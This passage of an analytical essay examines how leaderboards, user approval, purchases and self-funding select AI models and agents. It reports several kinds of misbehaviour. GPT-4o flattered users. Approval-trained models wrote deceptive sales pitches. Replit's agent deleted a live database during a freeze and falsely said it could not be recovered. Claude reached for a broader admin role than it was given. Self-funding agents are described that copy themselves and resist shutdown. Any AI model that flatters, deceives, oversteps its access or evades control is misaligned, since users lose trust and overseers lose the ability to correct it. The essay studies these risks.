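But this dispute is about whether the published score is fair. A lead due to luck shrinks as new votes come in, but a variant that voters prefer keeps its advantage. Arena says that helping developers find their best models is "a good thing". This is a fair defence of a leaderboard, but it also means developers are selecting models by what voters like. If the true scores of Meta's 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the most popular would score about 40 points above the average, by the same arithmetic as for the best of ten models. Choosing it would also select whatever made people like it, whether that was accuracy or charm.

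The site also supplies material for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena shows leading models more often to make the site better for visitors, so a popular model collects more data for its developer. To find out what such data are worth, the researchers fine-tuned one small model on three mixtures and compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

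| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at winning on Arena-style prompts but no better at answering factual questions. Wins were measured on ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so Arena rightly objects that the experiment doesn't measure gains in human votes.

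Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its results to make their models better match user preferences. Arena denies favouring large companies and says any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for.

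Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately, and Arena shares the results and conversations with the developers. A model that was tested privately now has a preliminary score until it gets enough new votes after release. This should remove most of the luck from the leaderboard, but it doesn't weaken selection for what voters like.

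### The Llama 4 version that people voted for

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 that belonged to a different version from the one people could download. Meta's announcement described the tested model as an "experimental chat version", but Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). This experimental version is the one that scored 1067 in the worked example. Its two scores can differ because adding the same number to every score in a ranking doesn't change the predictions, so only gaps between scores in the same ranking are meaningful.

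The standard version then entered the ranking and came 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which noted that score differences between models were often marginal. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena's rules hadn't specifically forbidden customized versions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

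The case suggests that tuning a model for votes can raise its ranking substantially. It's a weaker example of selection shaping later systems, because Meta didn't release the version of Maverick it advertised, and anyone who built on the downloadable version was using a model that voters liked less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far more opinions to draw on from users of ChatGPT, which 500 million people a week were using by then. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training went wrong.

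OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

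*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose among many candidate versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow the candidates to a handful, which it then gave to some of its users in A/B tests. The winner was a version called HH internally. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

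Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the model and judge how it feels, and some thought HH was slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company gave HH's good metrics more weight than a few people's impressions.

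The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately about absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

People preferred HH in the tests but then hated it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that HH was like New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then failed with customers. Compliments are pleasant at first but become tiresome when repeated too often. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because users who tried HH also came back more often. Probably many people liked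 it, and those who complained loudest weren't typical.

A/B tests can also detect very small differences between versions. If half of users return on any given day, a test with 160,000 people in each group would usually detect a rise to 50.5%. Those 320,000 people would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. A benchmark with 67 tasks can't detect a change nearly that small. A slight effect on return visits can therefore decide which version a company releases, even if no engineer would notice the trait that caused it.

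The withdrawal removed only some of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the last two updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Some sycophancy remained because it came in the same model as abilities OpenAI wanted, which is the situation the Price equation describes. GG also seems to have been popular with Arena voters. A GPT-4o version dated 26 March 2025, apparently the same one, ranked fifth when Gemini 2.5 Pro was first.

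### Return visits and a model that users wanted to keep

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by the time of the update. A company spokesperson defended it as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. People often do return because a product is useful, but they also return to things that are bad for them. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

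OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company can't assume that more visits mean its users are better off.

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 praised users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October it let customers choose among personalities, including a "friendly" one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes the warmer tone to users who missed GPT-4o.

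Competition probably mattered too. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some customers were asking for the less safe chatbot, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect customers' preferences to make AI systems safer.

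OpenAI later told outside developers that they would lose access to a version of GPT-4o on 16 February 2026 but gave no date for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to a news item on Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The people who object to such a retirement may be a small share of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

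Hendrycks argued that operators are less likely to switch off a system that people depend on. This happened with GPT-4o, whose retirement was delayed because users were attached to it. The effect had limits, since OpenAI withdrew HH within days and still made GPT-5 the default.

### Training models to win sales, votes and attention

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effect of approval more directly. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

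For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different life stories, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose and discarded the other. A second training method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages about 1,024 new items per task for false claims and other harms. The instructions had told the models to stay truthful.

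These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model:

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
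| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Every model became a little more successful, and deception rose in five of the six cases. For example, the product description for a watch case didn't mention what it was made of. The original model's sales pitch didn't either, but the model trained with text feedback advertised "soft and flexible silicone".

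El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it gives relative increases from low starting points. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from about 17 false posts by Qwen in 1,024 to 49, which is too large to put down to chance. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. The summary also pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales from a different training run, in which deception rose by only 5.7%.

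The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and education but no life story. On average, the models' success rose at least as much as before. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again, by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

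Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original Llama's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. On Arena, that win rate would correspond to a lead of a little over 40 points. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they couldn't discover false claims, such as a case being described as silicone when it wasn't.

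As in the made-up market with two kinds of agent, much depends on what customers notice. El and Zou's simulated customers see only the pitches, so they can notice almost no false claims. A shop that trained its sales model on purchases minus returns would select against at least some of the false claims. A political campaign has no equivalent of returns, and the author of a false post may never face any consequences. OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused the researchers' election data, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

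### Which traits these criteria favour

The evidence is strongest for agreeableness. OpenAI rewarded users' approval and got a more sycophantic model, which then won its A/B tests. The evidence for confidence is less direct. The invented claim about silicone suggests that an audience can prefer a definite claim it can't check to an honest omission, but El and Zou didn't measure confidence separately from deception.

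Whether selection favors models that users become attached to depends on the criterion a developer uses. A blind vote after one or two exchanges can hardly reward attachment, so a company that chose its models only by Arena scores would probably get charming ones. Counting how many users return each day can reward it, and might lead a company to choose models that people find hard to stop using.

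These preferences may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people judge language models by rising standards, and flattery that won votes in 2025 may work less well on more demanding voters. Arena has also added a mode for agents, where visitors can judge finished work as well as conversation.

### Reach without a goal

A chat model that keeps its users extends its reach, because more people consult it, their clicks and conversations help train its successors, and its developer has a reason to keep it running. That makes it selfish by Hendrycks's definition. The model doesn't have to want users for this to happen, because the developer does all the counting of users and copying of models.

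GPT-4o's known behaviour fits this simpler explanation. A thumbs-up rewards a single answer, so training on these ratings teaches a model to please its current user. If a user said they planned to stop using chatbots and wanted encouragement, a model that sought only approval would encourage them, while one with a lasting aim of keeping users would try to change their mind. HH's tendency to prolong conversations could be a sign of either aim, and OpenAI's accounts don't describe a test that would distinguish them.

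The distinction could become harder to maintain as developers look further ahead. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people tire of. But if a developer measured satisfaction by whether people still used the model a month later and made that a training reward, it would reinforce whatever kept them coming back, including dependence. An A/B test can only pick the most habit-forming of the few versions that engineers made, whereas reinforcement learning on return visits would search for more habit-forming behaviour and could teach a model to choose actions for their lasting effect on a person.

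## Which agents companies and individuals adopt and pay for

Unlike people who vote on a chat model's answer just after reading it, people who pay for an agent mostly judge work it did while they were busy with something else. They pay partly so that they don't have to watch it. Their choices could therefore favour agents that act on their own, or simply agents that do the job properly and so need less watching.

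Buyers' choices can favour agents that stop less often to ask questions or get permission. They can also favour agents that use wider access granted by the user, such as a password or control of a laptop, or agents that take access nobody gave them. Taking access without permission would matter most if buyers were selecting for it, although an agent may do this only to finish the job, without having a goal of gaining more access or resources.

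### How much freedom users give Claude Code

The best evidence on interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750.

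Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in ten turns is 61% for experienced users and 40% for newer ones. Experienced users still seem to be supervising, but differently. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

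The rise in auto-approve may overstate how much users change with experience. Anthropic notes that some may just be changing a default that didn't suit them. The 40% figure also includes only people who reached 750 sessions, so it leaves out those who tried auto-approve, had a bad experience and quit before then.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came partly from users giving the agent longer jobs or from improvements to the product, and not only from more capable models.

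Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what you would expect if people mainly want reliable work and intervene less once an agent provides it.

When users interrupted Claude, 32% of the time it was to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% of the time it was because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped by itself, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing passwords or other access, and 11% of the time it was to ask for approval. These pauses take up the user's time, and an agent that used a password it found in a file wouldn't need to ask for one. Selecting for fewer interruptions therefore somewhat favors agents that skip the pauses in which they would show restraint.

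### Prompts that people approve without reading

In August 2026 Anthropic removed most of the approval prompts from Claude Code. An automated check now reviews each action instead, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic made this the default for individual and team plans, and gave large companies longer to review it.

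Anthropic's main reason was that permission prompts weren't working. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do review some things carefully.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real customers may be more careful, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote.

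In the made-up market with two kinds of agent, the unrestrained agent won whenever customers noticed fewer than 40% of its violations. Customers who notice 13.6% are far below that threshold. The automated check catches far more than 40%, but customers usually stay after it blocks a violation, because Claude finds a safer route or asks the user and the work gets done. Blocking prevents harm, but it also makes a reckless model and a careful one look more alike to the person paying, so buyers will favour the careful one less. The developer can still select for restraint by counting the blocks.

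Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Busy teams may have been more likely to turn on auto mode, so it may account for only part of the difference.

### Revenue and user numbers

Coding agents quickly became a large business. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026), so the company hadn't earned that much from Claude Code in a year. OpenAI mostly publishes user numbers for its rival agent, Codex.

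| Month in 2026 | Claude Code, annualised revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over $2.5 billion | Roughly 0.8 million |
| June | Over $14 billion | Over 5 million |
| August | About $15 billion | 20 million |
| September | | Over 35 million, including ChatGPT Work |
| October | | Over 40 million, including ChatGPT Work |

The later revenue figures come from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), and the August figure is an estimate by the data firm TickerTrends. The user numbers for the first half of the year come from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and the February number is calculated from the growth reported there. The rest come from three Chinese news items: 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) and 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

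The number of Codex users grew partly because OpenAI changed what it counts. In July it began to report Codex together with ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app. 凤凰网科技's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't define an active user at the time, and that it reset or lifted usage limits each time it passed another million users. Some of the new users presumably came because the agent was already in an app they used, and some because they could use it more for the same price.

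Revenue is better evidence of what people value, but it doesn't separate their reasons for buying. A customer may choose Claude Code because it works alone for longer, writes better code, or costs less than hiring another programmer.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of agents that customers had built on its models, and no other field made up more than a few percent. DoNews suggests that programmers were easy to win over partly because their work has clear tasks and test results, so they can tell whether an agent has finished. This pattern fits a demand for reliable work better than a demand for autonomy for its own sake, which would give buyers less reason to concentrate on the field where checking is easiest. However, models are also particularly good at code.

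### OpenClaw and the access people will grant

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger, shows that many people will give an agent very wide access to their computers. It spread in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. A user sends it a request through WhatsApp or another messaging app, and it works on the user's computer until the task is done. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, it needs the user's passwords, browser history, cookies and all the files on the system to function as designed.

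Steinberger said that OpenClaw had 2 million visitors within a week of its release, according to Bizhankook. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious add-ons for the agent, reports that OpenClaw had more than 141,000 GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects. Visits and stars measure interest rather than regular use, but *ClawdPwned* also describes thousands of users connecting the agent to financial accounts, work chats and social media.

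Security problems followed almost at once. Tenable, a security company, lists a few hundred malicious add-ons, many control pages that users had left open to the internet, and flaws that let attackers run commands on a user's machine. The Chinese agency CNCERT blamed weak default settings combined with high-level system permissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026).

In most of these cases, outsiders could exploit access that the user had granted, not extra access that the agent had sought. A case closer to overreach involved Summer Yue, head of AI alignment at Meta, whose agent ignored instructions, according to the website OpenClaw Report. But ignoring an instruction is different from taking extra access, and one anecdote can't show how often either happens.

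Companies reacted much faster than individuals. In February, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted OpenClaw at work, and Kakao said it was protecting its information assets (Financial News, 2026). In March, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, not to install it on office devices (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026). For some employees, the ban also covered personal phones on the company network (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). People on Chinese resale sites began to offer paid help with uninstalling the agent (The Online Citizen, *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*, 2026).

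Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use of OpenClaw kept growing despite the warnings. Kakao even added support for it to a platform that connects AI agents to Kakao's maps, calendar and other services, according to Digital Today. Naver later gave Claude Code to its entire engineering organization, Anthropic reports, so it can't have objected to agents in general. These companies apparently wanted to control which agents could access their own data, though Kakao was willing to serve users who accepted the risk to theirs.

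### The database that Replit's agent deleted

The clearest case of a customer objecting to overreach involves Replit, whose agent builds apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent when it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's own business community, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it.

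According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote to Lemkin that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. A language model generates this kind of explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent exceeded its instructions by deleting the records, but it gained nothing from doing so.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days:

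- Replit would keep the database for development separate from the one with live customer data.
- Users would get better tools for restoring earlier versions.
- A planning mode would let them talk to the agent without any risk to their code.

Replit's current documentation confirms the separation, and the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. SaaStr praised the response but said users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze.

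The Stack called the incident a social media storm, since Replit had backups that Lemkin could have restored with one click. Some customers dislike the remedy of separating the development and production databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on a Replit forum, one user understands the reasons for the separation but finds it annoying and asks how to go back. Another explains how to connect the live app to the development database, which would undo the protection.

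Lemkin's complaint changed the product, but there is no sign that Replit lost many customers over it. Lemkin told Fortune that the changes were good steps, but they restricted what the agent could reach and did nothing directly to make the underlying model more restrained. Replit's later agents keep the safer design, but a model that ignores a freeze could still perform well within it.

### How companies limit their agents

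Companies that run agents mostly limit them in similar ways. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the actions in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these judgements and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of supervision may be lower. Human involvement was also less common on harder work, falling from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

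Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey in which Pan and colleagues found that the agents companies actually use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Companies may prefer such agents because they fear overreach or because more ambitious ones don't work well enough. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking companies that have cancelled an agent whether it failed at the work or exceeded its permissions.

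Some companies want both fewer interruptions and tighter limits. The payroll software company Gusto adopted Anthropic's auto mode because constant permission prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, but it does show a buyer rejecting the least restricted option, which would have interrupted people least.

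### Access that doesn't show in the finished work

There is fairly good evidence that buyers reward agents that interrupt them less, and OpenClaw's users show that many people will grant an agent wide access to get work done. There is very little evidence on whether buyers also reward agents that take access they weren't given. The known cases come from tests, complaints and developers' own monitoring, and none includes data on whether the customer then bought more or less.

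In one of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked it. Without the block, the person would have been able to see the bills and would have had no reason to look further. Any harm might have come months later, perhaps after an attacker gained access to the same role.

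Taking access it wasn't given can even make an agent look better. Suppose two agents each finish 100 jobs, 12 of which need access the customer hasn't given. One agent stops and asks 12 times. The other uses a password it found in a file and never asks. A customer who compares finished work and interruptions will prefer the second agent, and may call it more reliable. If that agent keeps the password, it will have even less need to ask next time. The customer only wanted fewer interruptions, but their choice rewards the agent for taking access.

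Published cheating rates, such as Gray Swan's, measure how a model behaves in test scenarios, not what an agent has done on a particular company's systems. To find that out, a customer would have to compare the access an agent holds after a job with the access the job needed. This takes someone who understands both, and many customers buy an agent to avoid that kind of work.

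## Agents that earn and hold their own money

Customers who hire a coding agent pay the company that sells it, and the agent never handles the money. Some developers now give agents their own money to spend on advertising, servers and the use of language models, and tell them to earn more. This is the most direct way to select agents for their ability to get resources, especially if an agent stops running when its money runs out. But so far, agents in real-money trials have mostly lost money. When every agent is losing money, choosing the one that loses the least tends to favor agents that do less.

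### How an agent can pay for things

Banks need to know which person or company is behind an account, so an agent usually depends on a sponsor to open one. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul, which the company gave $250 in a checking account and $100 on a virtual Visa card. Saul had great trouble spending the money. It created a new card through the bank's software but couldn't retrieve the security code, because that part of the bank's system was broken. Its login for the Visa card had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, which had an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer, but nobody had given it the required password.

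An AI agent can set up a cryptocurrency wallet without a sponsor. A secret number called a private key controls the wallet, and a program can generate one in a moment. The network accepts any payment signed with that key, whether a person or a program signed it. But anyone who copies the key can also spend the money, and in most set-ups whoever runs the server where the agent keeps the key can copy it.

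Payment standards let programs buy from each other without a checkout page. Under x402, a website answers an agent's request with the web's standard code for "payment required", a price and an address to pay. The agent's software signs a payment and repeats the request, and the site then delivers what was requested. Google's AP2 adds signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some services already accept cryptocurrency for language models and servers, so an agent with a wallet can buy what it needs to keep running.

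### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources for its own operation, with no need for continuing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Work through many steps, using accounts and servers that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its passwords |
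| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it, however much money it has |
| 3. Persistent | Start copies of itself on other servers and pass on its keys and memory | No single host, since other copies carry on |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy | No single company or authority |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue R over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating costs:

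E[R] ≥ C(model use) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

Suppose an agent sells poster designs for $5 each. Every day it spends $12 on model use, $2 on tools, $1 on hosting, $1 on fees and $4 on failed attempts, a total of $20. It breaks even at four sales a day. At three sales it loses $5 a day, so $100 in savings will last 20 days. At five sales it gains $5 a day, so in 20 days it can save $100 for a second copy of itself.

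Breaking even on average isn't enough to survive, because sales vary. If customers arrive at random, an agent that averages exactly the four sales a day it needs to break even will eventually have a bad enough run to use up any fixed reserve. An agent that averages five sales a day and starts with $20 still has about a 16% chance of ever going broke. If it starts with $100, the chance is about one in 10,000. An agent that has to cover its own costs therefore has a good reason to build up savings, even if it doesn't want money for anything else.

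Level 3 also requires new copies to appear faster than hosts and platforms shut them down. Even then, survival isn't guaranteed. If each copy, on average, starts another every 20 days and lasts 30 days, the population tends to grow, but a family that begins with one copy still has a two-in-three chance of dying out.

Qu and colleagues argue that all the parts of a Level 4 agent already exist and that such agents are possible in the near term. They cite benchmarks in which agents' work on single tasks was worth more than it cost, and a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Whether that agent broke even depends on what it cost to run. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that agents on one of its models cost roughly $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week running nonstop. At the $5.60 an hour that Bottleneck Labs spent on model use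 in a later trial, a week would cost over $900.

But Qu and colleagues concede that evidence from isolated tasks falls well short of showing that an agent can run a real business. A real business has to keep finding work while prices change, strangers try to trick it and platforms ban accounts that look automated.

### Truth Terminal and Automaton

Truth Terminal is the best-known agent with a fortune. Qu and colleagues describe it as an autonomous chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a 2025 BBC headline called it a crypto millionaire fighting to become a person. Its wealth is weak evidence that an agent can earn a living. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. A wallet can gain a million dollars because speculators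 bid up a coin it already holds, without the agent selling anything useful. The balance also doesn't show who chose the transactions, or whether the chatbot could have spent the money without its developer.

Conway Research's *Automaton* is software for an agent that has to pay its own running costs. When first started, an automaton creates an Ethereum wallet and begins to follow a "genesis prompt" from its creator. It pays for model use and servers out of its balance. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. When little is left, it looks for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. A successful automaton can set up a new server, fund a new wallet and write the genesis prompt for a "child". Conway Research writes that "selection pressure decides which lineages survive."

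The makers call the automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence, but this describes the software's purpose. They give no earnings figures for any automaton and no example of one that has covered its costs. The software also includes a command for the creator to add funds, so an automaton could last for months because its creator kept paying for it. In that case, it would be selected for its appeal to its creator.

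If automatons do come to depend on their own income, they will be the closest thing yet to the feral AI that Boudry and Friederich had in mind, since no person would choose which agents reproduce. Selection would act on what the parent passes on, such as the code it has rewritten and the prompt it writes for the child, rather than on model parameters, because parent and child can run on the same commercial language models. An instruction to save more or to turn away fewer customers could spread this way.

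As a partial safeguard, Conway Research has every automaton inherit three laws that it can't edit. They forbid fraud and spam, and require an automaton to accept its own end rather than harm anyone. But an automaton can pass on the wording of the laws without passing on good compliance with them. If cheating is profitable, automatons whose other instructions lead them to interpret the laws loosely will leave more descendants.

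### Real shops and a café

The first real-money trials had much more modest aims. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid a negative balance, which would mean bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices, and paid Andon Labs by the hour to fill the shelves.

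Claudius lost money, largely by being too nice. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and suggests that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions instead.

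A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers newer models with better tools. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Another AI agent, acting as chief executive, cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive agent. A person had to check each purchase before either agent could complete it, and the agents still needed a lot of help with customers who tricked them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt at the Wall Street Journal, where reporters set out to manipulate the agent into giving away its stock.

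Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of turning a profit. Luna hired staff but got their schedules wrong and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. By September, Slashdot had relayed a visitor's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

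The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona, had a better start. PYMNTS covered it enthusiastically in May, two weeks after the opening, in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But in the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, according to Andon's own report, which Willison recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). On many days Mona's model use alone cost at least as much as the café took in. The café is therefore well short of the break-even condition, under which income would also have to cover rent, wages and ingredients.

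### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents far fewer rules. In its first 24-hour trial, an agent called Saul, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to grow an existing iPhone app "as much as possible". Saul improved the code and looked for places to advertise, but websites' bot defences kept stopping it. Near the deadline, it arranged a $99.50 campaign with a user-testing service to gain users, and set up the campaign to encourage testers to pay for the app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

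Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a larger trial. Each of the seven agents ran on a different company's model and had 72 hours, $300, an unlocked computer, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the agents spent about $360 of their money, and Bottleneck Labs spent about another $2,800 on model use. The agents sent 2,797 emails and made nothing from customers.

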